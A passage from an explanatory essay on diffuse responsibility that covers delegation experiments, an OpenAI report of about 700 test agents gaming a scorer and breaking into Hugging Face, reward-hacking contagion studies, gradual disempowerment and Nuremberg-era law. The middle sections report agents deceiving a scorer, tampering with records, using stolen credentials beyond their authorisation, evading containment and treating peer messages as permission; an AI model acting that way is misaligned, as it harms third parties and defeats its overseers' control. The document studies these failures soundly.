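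Köbis and colleagues also report an experiment that used tax instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, 35 per cent of which went to the Red Cross. When an instruction asked the agent to declare nothing, 61 per cent of the machine agents did so, compared with 26 per cent of the human ones. In both groups, 35 per cent ignored the instruction and declared everything. Humans were more likely to comply in part, with 39 per cent declaring some of the income, compared with 4 per cent of the machines.

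Such half-hearted compliance matters in a large organisation because superiors have to spend time pressing reluctant subordinates, as Eichmann did with Dannecker's successor in Paris. They would not have to spend that time on a machine that follows harmful instructions in full. But a machine that refuses them in full helps the victims more than an official who complies half-heartedly.

The researchers also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about honesty and harm made GPT-4 report honestly in most cases, but the three newer models mostly kept cheating in the dice task. Only an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the user's message, worked well on all four models. This is hard to do in practice because somebody has to foresee each kind of dishonesty and write a ban for it.

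These four models date from 2023 and 2024, and AI companies have since released much more capable ones, so we cannot use the percentages to estimate how often a current model would cheat for its user. Even among these four, the newer models were not necessarily better, since the oldest responded best to warnings. The results for human behaviour should remain relevant for longer, because they do not depend on which models are available. Each model worked alone for one person, so the experiments did not test what might happen when many AI agents work together.

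Delegating to machines, like delegating to people, does not always make the result worse. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that delegating to artificial agents made behaviour more cooperative in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. A player who sets a policy in advance may think about what the whole group needs, and cannot later back out of it in irritation. But everyone in that game stands to lose if the group fails. In the die and tax experiments, the person giving the instruction profited and someone else bore the loss, which is much closer to the position of an official harming people outside his office.

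### From a short session to a career

The people in Köbis's first experiment could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, and those in Bonn could gain €10, while an official may stand to gain a promotion or lose his livelihood. The harm in the experiments was also small, so the higher personal stakes don't necessarily mean that people in real organisations behave much worse. Many people who would misreport a die roll for a few cents would not take food from a village to get promoted. The experiments show that vagueness and shared decisions can change what people do when the temptation is modest, but not how large the change would be when a career and many lives are at stake.

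Most of the sessions also lasted about an hour. In those that allowed people to learn, behaviour mostly got worse. The first players in Zurich delegated more often, and the groups in the donation experiment gave less. This is consistent with the gradual slide Vaughan described at NASA, but ten rounds among strangers are a poor model of years in an office, where colleagues can teach each other to accept more damage but can also organise, complain to an ombudsman or talk to a newspaper.

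A more basic difference is that none of these experiments divided the facts among the participants, whereas in the solvent example they were spread across the town's four offices. The people in Bonn had watched a video of mice dying, and the players in Zurich knew exactly what an unfair division would cost the others. The experiments are most relevant to officials who knew roughly what was happening and found it easier to take part because others were doing so too. They are much less relevant to the officials who approved the Challenger launch without hearing of the engineers' objections.

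Experimenters also assign people to their roles, usually at random, and their results include those who refuse. About 18 per cent of the Bonn participants who were certain that refusing would save no mice refused anyway. In an organisation, such people may resign or their superiors may move them to other work, and more willing colleagues may replace them. The same policy could then become harsher over the years even if no official changed his mind.

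## AI agents acting together: recorded incidents and swarm experiments

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were among tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing at once. No person had told them to break in. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking someone without authorisation.

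Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the company's systems and how it had trained the agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on what the agents did and wrote. For this second account, OpenAI gave access to three outsiders, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

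### A scorer the agents misunderstood

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can exploit security flaws. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. An automated scorer then passes or fails the agent.

Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw does not give an attacker enough access. The test's designers estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 per cent of them. OpenAI found that its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent. If the designers' estimate is right, models must already have "passed" some impossible tasks in ways that nobody intended.

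OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But on the evening of 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a place where other agents could read its notes, and asked them for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had ever solved.

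These agents had much the same local goal of getting a pass from the scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting those flags, because OpenAI's scorer did not check whether an agent had used the specified flaw. But they had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym, which led them to expect that check, so they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to deceive it.

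The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped its private data would include records of other runs of the test, which might hold clues about the scorer. After one agent found a way in on 11 July, hundreds of others abandoned their work to join the attack, which came to involve over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board. They ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's containment and monitoring had failed, and the company did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

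### How agents justified carrying on

Models like these write out their reasoning before they act, and the investigators could read it. Agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One justified continuing by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues used a program to classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. The program classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as trying to help other agents. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, the example of other agents more often made the attack seem acceptable than provided the reason to join it.

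Some agents treated a message from another agent as permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped before running code on Hugging Face's system because it had no authority to harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent welcomed this as authorisation and went ahead. The sender had no more authority than the first agent, whereas Milgram's participants had reason to think that the experimenter was in charge.

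Agents also developed a system of vetoes. One announced a risky step and promised to wait for objections, but allowed only about 40 seconds. Another asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A third agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the email was never sent. The third agent appears to be the same one that had found the stolen Hugging Face passwords and worked out the first way in, and it objected only to the email, not to the rest of the attack.

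A few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues describe one that called the attack malicious and took no part in it. Another would not restart or delete Hugging Face's servers, but kept using its stolen credentials. OpenAI quotes other agents that withdrew, and reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Neither account gives the number of refusals, and an agent that saw the board and quietly went back to its own task would be easy to miss.

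In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered reporting their concerns to a person, and none that did so. One wrote that reporting exposed passwords was not its task, and another noted that it had no user to notify. None of them looked for a way to reach someone, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were a proper authority.

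If each of 1,200 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that nobody would do so is about six in a million. The agents in the attack were less varied than people, because about 95 per cent of them were copies of one model, so nearly all of them probably shared any blind spot. But OpenAI had also not given them an obvious way to report a problem, so their silence is weak evidence about what they would have done if they had had one.

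### What the investigators could and could not check

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions with the investigators. The scope left out the training runs in May, when agents had first communicated in this way, and the company's safeguards and response. OpenAI supplied all the data and could remove anything non-public from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not run the internal research model behind most of the attack.

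The investigators had six days on site, over three visits. They first worked with roughly 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The final set covered a little over 90 per cent. In about 7 per cent of these transcripts, agents had tampered with the records while trying out ways to fool the scorer. All the tampering the investigators found was small and obvious, but they may have missed better attempts.

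The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgements during drafting, but that they stand by their conclusions.

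The counts of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable, but the account of motives is less so. A model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behaviour, so it should be treated with the same caution as an official's testimony.

### How far the comparison with officials holds

By 11 July the agents were acting more like conspirators than like the four offices in the solvent example. They openly discussed the target and divided up the work. Several agents gave directions. One with a large computing budget sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work derived from these assignments. Other agents coordinated the attack itself. None of the agents was in the position of the licensing clerk, who had no reason to doubt the approvals in the file.

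The many-hands claim describes how the attack began much better than how agents carried it out. Nobody had set out on 8 July to attack Hugging Face. An agent with an impossible task asked for help, and other agents answered with the flags. But the agents expected the scorer to fail any agent that had seen a flag improperly, so they had to hide that they had seen them. That led them to study the scorer, and then to look for clues on other companies' computers. The sequence resembles Mommsen's cumulative radicalisation, though the harm is not remotely comparable with that of the Nazi state.

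Competition played little part in this escalation. In Breton and Wintrobe's model, officials outdo one another to win rewards, whereas these agents mostly shared what they found. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Some agents recruited volunteers and pressed them to keep their promises. One volunteer still had a very large budget, but decided that a sacrifice was rational because its prospects were already close to nil.

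Training may explain some of this. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It had also accidentally rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original, and the automated training process rewarded the result. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during training, as did agents sharing data with one another without permission.

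On the scale of central direction, the attack is closest to a rewarded aim. No person explicitly ordered it. OpenAI's staff had authorised the agents to break into the programs assigned to them, but not into Hugging Face. The fit is imperfect because a superior who sets a rewarded aim does not say how to reach it, whereas the ExploitGym instructions required agents to use only the specified flaw. A company has a similar problem when its manual forbids a shortcut but its bonus scheme pays for it. In this case, though, nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the shortcut, and OpenAI says it had fixed the vast majority of the loopholes it noticed.

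The many-hands claim fits the people at OpenAI better than it fits the agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June on-call staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using such a board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July agents' heavy use of an internal system caused an outage. The leaders who dealt with it the next day did not know about the board or understand its importance. They fixed the faults they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. As at NASA in 1986, several groups each had part of the information. This is OpenAI's own account, and the outside investigators had no mandate to test it.

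### Experiments on how cheating spreads

The incident cannot show how much the agents influenced one another, because those that found the message board were mostly stuck and already looking for a way around the test. Many might have cheated anyway. An experimenter can measure that influence by controlling what each agent sees.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program and could run some tests on it, but one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code that merely produced the answer the faulty test expected. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed, or stop and report the problem. In some versions, agents could also see what their teammates had submitted and whether an automated check had accepted it.

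These results come from several of the experiments, all with the same OpenAI model:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| The task, and a sentence saying that code which passes the tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same kind of cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat with no mark, and a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
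| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and the same kind of warning | 82% |

The second row is the closest example of a rewarded aim. The sentence only described what would count as success. It did not permit cheating, and the rule against cheating stayed in place. Of the 68 agents that saw the sentence, 30 broke the rule, compared with 4 of 68 in a similar group that did not see it.

Vaid argues that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. Changing the label on a cheat changed how many agents copied it, which supports this claim. But a teammate's cheat also shows an agent how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. This probably explains why many agents copied rejected cheats. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

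Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but reached only 12 per cent in networks where honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, with the same model and the same kind of network, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends a good deal on the task.

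Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so this result does not show that Anthropic's models are safe in general. Vaid's paper is a preprint that covers only programming tasks with one faulty test, and most of its agents ran on a single model. Even so, it supports the claim that one agent's cheating can cause another's much better than the Hugging Face transcripts do.

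Google DeepMind saw cheating spread in a group of agents doing research (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*). According to Vaid, some agents reported a cheat to the rest of the group but lacked the tools to stop it from spreading.

Vaid's results suggest one reason such reports can fail. A warning works well before the system has accepted a cheat, but much less well afterwards. Sandra Palmen's memo to her managers at the Dutch tax service also came late, after the service had been applying its rule for years and the courts had approved it.

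The DeepMind study shows that agents can detect and report one another's cheating, which the agents at OpenAI hardly did. Because it is a single case with no comparison group, it doesn't show how often agents will do this, or whether the cheat would have spread further if no agent had reported it. To find out, researchers would need to run many such groups and let agents in only some of them remove a bad result or call in a person.

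### Losing control through many small delegations

People can recognise an attack on a company as wrong and stop it. By 25 July, OpenAI had shut down all work with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Some researchers worry about a slower loss of control, in which no agent breaks a rule and every delegation looks sensible to the person making it.

Andrew Critch imagined a case of this kind in his essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, and gradually let it make the decisions itself. The most automated companies work faster, win business from the others, and trade more and more with each other. Eventually people cannot follow what these companies are doing and depend on them too heavily to shut them down. The companies then use up resources that people need to survive. Critch stresses that the outcome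 does not depend on any particular company, because a competitor replaces any company that refuses to automate. The students in Bonn who took €10 for the death of a mouse could likewise have reasoned that someone else would take the money if they refused.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to culture and government. They start from the premise that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do people's work more cheaply, each firm or ministry has a reason to use it, and those that hold back fall behind. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them.

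People could lose economic and political power without any AI system seeking it. A state that raises most of its money by taxing wages has a practical reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, whatever its ministers think of them. If most of its revenue comes from companies run by AI, that reason weakens, even if no minister decides to neglect anyone. Citizens can still vote, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state influence one another, so people who have lost economic power may find it harder to use politics to regain it.

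The obvious reply is that people can own property without working. If automated companies make large profits, their shareholders get richer, and a government can tax the profits and share them out. Pensioners in many countries live well without working. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that property and pensions depend on a state that enforces them, and that today's pensioners live in states that still need their children to work. That answer is plausible, but it depends on the disputed claim that governments protect people mainly because people are useful to them.

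Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what their users intend, raised a different objection to Critch's story. If AI systems really served their owners, the owners could ask them where things were heading and get their help in preventing it. If a company ends up destroying what its owners need, its software is not doing what they want, so the software is at fault as well as competition. This objection is strong against the later parts of Critch's story but weaker against the early parts, because an owner may foresee the outcome and still lose business by being the only one to hold back. Owners would then need an agreement or a law that binds their competitors too.

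People can also reverse a delegation. The Australian government ended Robodebt, and the Dutch courts eventually abandoned the all-or-nothing rule. Both reversals took years and needed judges, lawyers and journalists who did not depend on the systems they were criticising. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues is most worrying for a society that has handed those jobs to AI as well.

Oil-rich states offer a partial test of the claim that governments neglect people they do not need, because they can raise money without taxing many workers. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found that oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that oil has held back democracy since about 1980, after many governments had taken control of the profits.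 But an oil state still needs soldiers and police officers, so it is only a mild version of what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Better evidence would come from organisations that have already handed decisions to AI. The argument would gain support if some of them tried to put people back in charge and found they could no longer do the work or afford to compete, or if governments became less responsive to voters as taxes on wages made up less of their revenue. It would lose support if organisations regularly took decisions back at modest cost, or if competitors kept to a shared rule requiring human control.

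The Hugging Face incident provides a little evidence on each side. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards and accepted research delays, so a company in a competitive industry can slow down, at least for a while and after a public embarrassment. But the outside investigators had to rely on a model they did not fully trust for most of their reading. They thought a careful person with enough time would have made fewer mistakes, though no group of people could have read the transcripts in the time available.

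## Who is responsible when many contributed: philosophical tests and court judgments

An investigator with a perfect record of what every official or program did would still have to decide whom to blame for the result. Philosophers and logicians have proposed precise tests for this, and courts have had to decide it for people whose part in mass murder ranged from organising deportations to typing letters.

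### Blaming the top and blaming everyone

Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980 and argued that the two usual answers to it distort the idea of responsibility. One answer is to blame whoever is highest in the chain of command. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of old student notes on the paper, records two of his objections to this answer. Superiors have only imperfect control over their subordinates, and a leader who "accepts full responsibility" can cut short the search for those at fault with little harm to himself. Mark Rutte, for example, won an election soon after his government resigned over the Dutch benefits scandal.

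The other answer, to blame the organisation or everyone in it equally, makes Roger Boisjoly as responsible as the managers who stopped listening to him, even though he argued against launching Challenger.

Thompson prefers personal responsibility, judged by what each official caused, knew and was free to do. Much of his argument concerns excuses, such as the common one that someone else would have done it if the official had not. In an organisation this is quite likely to be true, but he points out that if it excuses one official, it also excuses every possible replacement, so nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had other sufficient acts been absent.

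He is also sceptical of officials who claim they had no choice. They usually mean that they did not choose their options. Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship, did not choose his options either, but he is still responsible for which one he picks. Investigators can also identify more of the people responsible by describing the harm more narrowly. For example, somebody may well be responsible for skipping the usual safety precautions at an oil well, even if nobody is responsible for all the damage from the spill.

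### Two signatures out of three

Suppose a ministry can stop food aid to a district if two of three officials sign the order. The officials, Anna, Boris and Clara, know that people will starve, and all three sign at the same moment without consulting each other.

Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the person's act, which is called the but-for test. If Anna had refused, the signatures of Boris and Clara would still have been enough, and the same is true of the other two. By this test, none of the three caused the starvation, which is absurd.

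In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) use a test from legal theory that avoids this result. Under this test, known as NESS, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of things that actually happened. Anna's and Boris's signatures are sufficient together, and Anna's is necessary to that pair because Boris's alone would not be enough. Anna's signature is therefore a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the other two. They give the example of three walkers who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two could have managed it.

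Recent formal work mostly uses a stricter counterfactual test. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, hold a person responsible only if they had a way to prevent the outcome no matter what everyone else did. This is the guarantee test in the table.

| What happened | Causes by the but-for test | Responsible by the guarantee test | Causes by the NESS test |
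|---|---|---|---|
| Two signatures needed, all three sign | Nobody | Nobody | All three |
| Two signatures needed, only Anna and Boris sign | Anna and Boris | Nobody | Anna and Boris |
| Three signatures needed, all three sign | All three | All three | All three |

When only Anna and Boris sign, either of them would have saved the district by refusing. But neither could have been sure of this beforehand, because Clara might have signed. It would be strange to acquit them both for that reason, so the guarantee test is a poor guide to blame. It is more useful to someone designing a procedure, who wants to know whether any one person can stop a harmful measure whatever the others do.

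Some writers also try to measure how much each person contributed. In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed counting how many other people's choices would have to change before a given person's choice became decisive. The person's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by one more than that number. When all three officials sign and two signatures are enough, one other official would have to withhold a signature, so each official's degree is ½. If the rule requires all three signatures, each official's degree is 1.

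Braham and van Hees instead count the sufficient sets in which a person is necessary. Suppose a measure needs the minister's signature and that of at least one of two deputies, and all three sign. The sufficient sets are the minister with the first deputy, the minister with the second, and all three together. The minister is necessary in all three sets, but each deputy in only one. This gives the minister three-fifths of the causal contribution and each deputy one-fifth. These shares do not measure blame, since a deputy who invented the measure may deserve more blame than a minister who barely read it.

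For moral responsibility, Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, add that the person must have chosen autonomously and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. The alternative only has to make the person less likely to be one of the causes of the harm, even if it would not prevent the harm. Anna could have refused to sign. The district would still have starved, but she would not have been one of the causes. All three officials are therefore responsible, and so are the students in Bonn who accepted €10 in exchange for the death of mice, however little difference a refusal would have made.

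### Gaps that remain

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no individual is responsible under a given test. The starving district is an example under the guarantee test, but not under Braham and van Hees's account.

Their account leaves other gaps. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees describe two friends who forget to agree on which of two places to meet, guess differently and miss each other. Neither could have made a better guess, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting. A gap can also arise when people act on false but justified beliefs. Braham and van Hees once argued that such cases were too peculiar to matter much in committees, but they now concede that this argument is not very convincing outside them.

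The case of the licensing clerk who trusted the solvent file shows that they were right to concede it. The formal theory helps little here because it mostly assumes that everyone knows what each combination of choices will lead to.

Braham and van Hees also prove that, unless one person can dictate the outcome, a procedure without gaps in responsibility must sometimes make different people responsible for different features of the same result, which they call fragmentation. In their example, a university committee is split evenly among three candidates, Alice and Ben, who are theorists, and Charlie, who is not, and the chairman's vote gives Ben the job. A member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a theorist but not for the hiring of a man, and the reverse holds for a member who voted for Charlie.

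They would rather accept fragmented responsibility than gaps in responsibility or a dictator. This seems right for a large organisation, where people do different work anyway. But it lets an official argue that the part he answers for was harmless, and someone then has to judge how much each part mattered.

### Deciding in turn

People can close some gaps in responsibility by acting in a fixed order, each knowing what the earlier ones did. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, imagine two factories, each with enough waste to kill all the fish in a river. If they decide at the same time whether to dump it, neither can guarantee that the fish will survive, so by the guarantee test neither is responsible if the fish die. If the second factory decides after seeing that the first has not dumped its waste, it can guarantee that the fish will survive, so it is responsible if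 it kills them. Give-way signs set a similar order for drivers. For three such factories, *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) calls simultaneous decisions probably the worst option if the aim is individual responsibility.

Even if the factories act in a fixed order, there can be a gap in responsibility. If the first factory dumps its waste, the fish die, and nobody is responsible because neither factory could have guaranteed their survival. Jiang and Naumov therefore ask who is responsible for the gap. They call the first factory second-order responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, because if it had kept its waste, the second factory would have been responsible for any dead fish.

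The same reasoning applies to the three officials if Anna signs first, then Boris, then Clara. Neither Anna nor Boris could have been sure of stopping the order, and by Clara's turn it had already passed. But if Anna or Boris had refused, Clara's decision would have settled whether the order passed, and she would have been responsible. Anna and Boris are therefore second-order responsible. Clara has neither first-order nor higher-order responsibility, although her signature is a cause by the NESS test and she was as willing as the others to let people starve.

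Jiang and Naumov prove that when each person in a group acts once, in turn, at least one of them is always responsible at some order no higher than the number of people. However, it is hard to blame someone much for responsibility of a very high order. According to *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023), a first-order gap often means that managers assigned tasks without making anyone accountable, and a second-order gap often means that leaders did not define the managers' roles properly.

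Thompson reaches a similar position without the logic. He wants organisations to appoint overseers who must look for dangerous flaws in how the work is organised, so that people know whom to blame if the flaws remain. The overseers need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because much of what they need to know comes from friends inside the organisation. He admits that this solution to the problem of many hands involves even more people.

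The opposite of a gap is diffusion, which in this formal work means more than one person is responsible. If all three officials have to sign, each can point to the other two. Naumov and Tao prove that when people decide in turn and know all the earlier choices, they can rule out diffusion only through an "elected dictatorship", in which the earlier steps select one person who then decides alone. With two people, one must be a dictator from the start. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) shows that, when everyone has full information, ruling out gaps also requires an elected dictatorship.

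These theorems are less bleak than they sound because they require someone to be responsible for every outcome, good or bad. An organisation that only wants someone to answer for harm can require every official's signature, which allows diffusion of responsibility but leaves no gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025) say in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* that many procedures avoid both problems when people act once each in a fixed order. They also prove that checking a procedure for either problem is computationally hard, so a quick general method is unlikely to exist for large organisations.

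Requiring several approvals helps only if doing nothing is safe. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it, so the prisoner dies if the board refuses. Under the guarantee test, neither is responsible, because the board could not have made the governor agree and the governor could not have overruled the board.

### Holding the group itself responsible

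Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can itself be fit to be held responsible, because it can face a choice between right and wrong, form a judgement about it, and control what people do in its name. Part of their case rests on procedures that can produce a decision no member supports. This can happen when a committee may approve a scheme only if it is lawful, affordable and safe, and the members vote on each question separately.

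| | Lawful? | Affordable? | Safe? | Own view of the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | Reject |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

The majority answers commit the committee to approving a scheme that every member would reject. Pettit claims that in such a case the group may be responsible although none of its members is, and he calls this the problem of no hands. He warns that if we never blamed groups, people could deliberately organise themselves so that nobody would be responsible for the harm they did together.

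Braham and van Hees reply that any member could have stopped the scheme by answering one question dishonestly. On their view, the gap exists only if we think that voting dishonestly would have been wrong. Duijf and Van De Putte examine whether gaps can arise even when members may vote dishonestly. Members of a real committee could also have objected to the procedure once they saw where it was leading, so they would rarely all have a complete excuse.

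List and Pettit argue that blaming the group does not excuse its members, who remain responsible for designing the organisation and carrying out its decisions. The group's responsibility is additional to theirs. This works in theory, but in practice a prosecutor or parliament may stop looking for individuals once an organisation has paid. Thompson also notes that punishing only the organisation still affects individuals, who may be the wrong ones. For example, taxpayers are paying for the Robodebt settlements.

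English law used to make it hard to convict a company when the fault was spread among many people. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A public inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. But a court could convict the company of manslaughter only if a senior person whose acts counted as the company's own was also guilty, and the trial collapsed in 1990 because prosecutors could not prove this against anyone. Under an act passed in 2007, a British company can be convicted over a death if the way its senior managers organised its work was a substantial part of a gross breach of its duty of care.

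### Orders and knowledge at Nuremberg

Criminal courts focus more on what a defendant knew and did than on whether refusing would have changed the outcome. The International Military Tribunal tried 22 leading Nazis at Nuremberg in 1945 and 1946. Its charter did not allow superior orders as a full defence, but judges could reduce a sentence because of them. The judges wrote that the real test was "whether moral choice was in fact possible". Such a choice was usually possible. Browning wrote in 1992 that no defendant in hundreds of post-war trials had been able to document severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

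The judges also held that Hitler was not solely to blame. He could not have waged aggressive war alone, they wrote, and those who cooperated knowing his aims had joined his plan. The judges acquitted Hjalmar Schacht, the central banker who had helped finance German rearmament, because prosecutors had not proved that he knew its purpose was aggressive war.

The tribunal could also declare whole organisations criminal. It did this to the SS, but limited the finding to members who had joined or stayed knowing of its crimes, or had taken part in them. It declined to declare the cabinet criminal, partly because the cabinet had not really acted as a group after 1937. Mommsen thought the collapse of cabinet government had helped to radicalise the regime. That collapse also helped to protect the cabinet from being declared criminal, though it did not protect the individual ministers who stood trial.

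In 1947 Franz Schlegelberger, who had run the justice ministry, told an American tribunal at Nuremberg that he had stayed in office because a worse man would have replaced him. This was a version of the excuse that someone else would have done it. The judges accepted that a worse man did succeed him, but they sentenced Schlegelberger to life imprisonment for the persecution he had supported with his ministry's authority.

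A British military court in Hamburg was more lenient towards a man without power. In 1946 it tried three men from a firm that had supplied Auschwitz with Zyklon B, the poison used in the gas chambers. It sentenced the owner and his deputy to death but acquitted Joachim Drosihn, the firm's gassing technician. The court's legal adviser had said that knowing what the gas was for could not make Drosihn guilty if he was in no position to influence or prevent its supply.

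### The Eichmann judgment on distance

In 1961 the Jerusalem District Court had to decide how to classify a man who had organised deportations but had not personally killed the deportees. Criminal law usually separates the killer from those who advise or help him. The judges thought this distinction unsuited to a crime with so many participants at so many levels. They held that anyone who knew of the plan to exterminate the Jews and worked to advance it was a principal offender in the whole crime, even if he had worked on only one part.

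A desk official's distance from the victims was therefore no excuse. The judges wrote that, in general, "the degree of responsibility increases as we draw further away" from the person who holds the weapon, because those further away are often in command. This fits Eichmann, whatever his motives, but some people far from the killing have no authority, such as a typist in his office.

The ruling depends heavily on whether the defendant knew of the plan. The judges convicted Eichmann of the crime of exterminating the Jewish people only for the period from August 1941, by which time they were satisfied that he knew of the plan. They treated his earlier persecution of Jews as crimes against humanity. The rule would not have covered an official who moved trains without knowing of the plan.

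### Joint criminal enterprise

Duško Tadić was a café owner and local politician in north-western Bosnia. In June 1992 he was with an armed Serb group that entered the village of Jaskići, beat people and took men away. Five other men from the village were found shot dead after the group left. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia acquitted Tadić of these murders in 1997 because there was no evidence that he had taken part in the shooting.

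The tribunal's appeal judges reversed this in 1999, using a doctrine now known as joint criminal enterprise. They drew it from trials held after the Second World War and divided it into three forms:

- Members of a group share the intention to commit a crime, and each is guilty of it whoever carries it out.
- Staff of a camp or similar system know that it exists to mistreat people and intend to further it.
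- A member of a group commits a crime outside the common plan, and the others are also guilty if they could foresee it and willingly took the risk.

The judges convicted Tadić under the third form because he shared the group's aim of driving non-Serbs out of the area by force and could foresee that someone might be killed.

Critics joke that the doctrine's initials stand for "just convict everyone". They object most to the third form, which allows a court to convict someone of murder even if they did not intend anyone to die. At first, courts applying the doctrine also paid little attention to how much a person had contributed. In 2007 the appeal judges said a contribution need not be substantial but should at least be significant. In 2010 judges at the Cambodian tribunal refused to use the third form because they found too little support for it in the law of the 1970s. In 2016 the UK Supreme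 Court abandoned a similar rule in English law, holding that foresight is only evidence of intention.

The International Criminal Court has a stricter rule for those it treats as joint perpetrators. In the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, its judges required an essential contribution to the common plan, meaning that the plan would have failed without it. This comes close to a test of whether the person was pivotal. Read strictly, the rule would not count Anna, Boris and Clara as joint perpetrators when two signatures were enough, because no single signature was essential. The court could still convict them on the lesser ground of knowingly helping a group to commit a crime.

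None of this covers the harm described by the strict form of the many-hands claim. Joint criminal enterprise requires a shared criminal purpose, and officials who each pursue a local goal do not have one.

### From the camp guard to the camp secretary

For decades German courts convicted few of the people who had kept the camps running. In 1969 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest criminal court, refused to treat everyone on the Auschwitz staff as a participant in all the murders there. Prosecutors generally took this to mean they had to link each defendant to specific killings.

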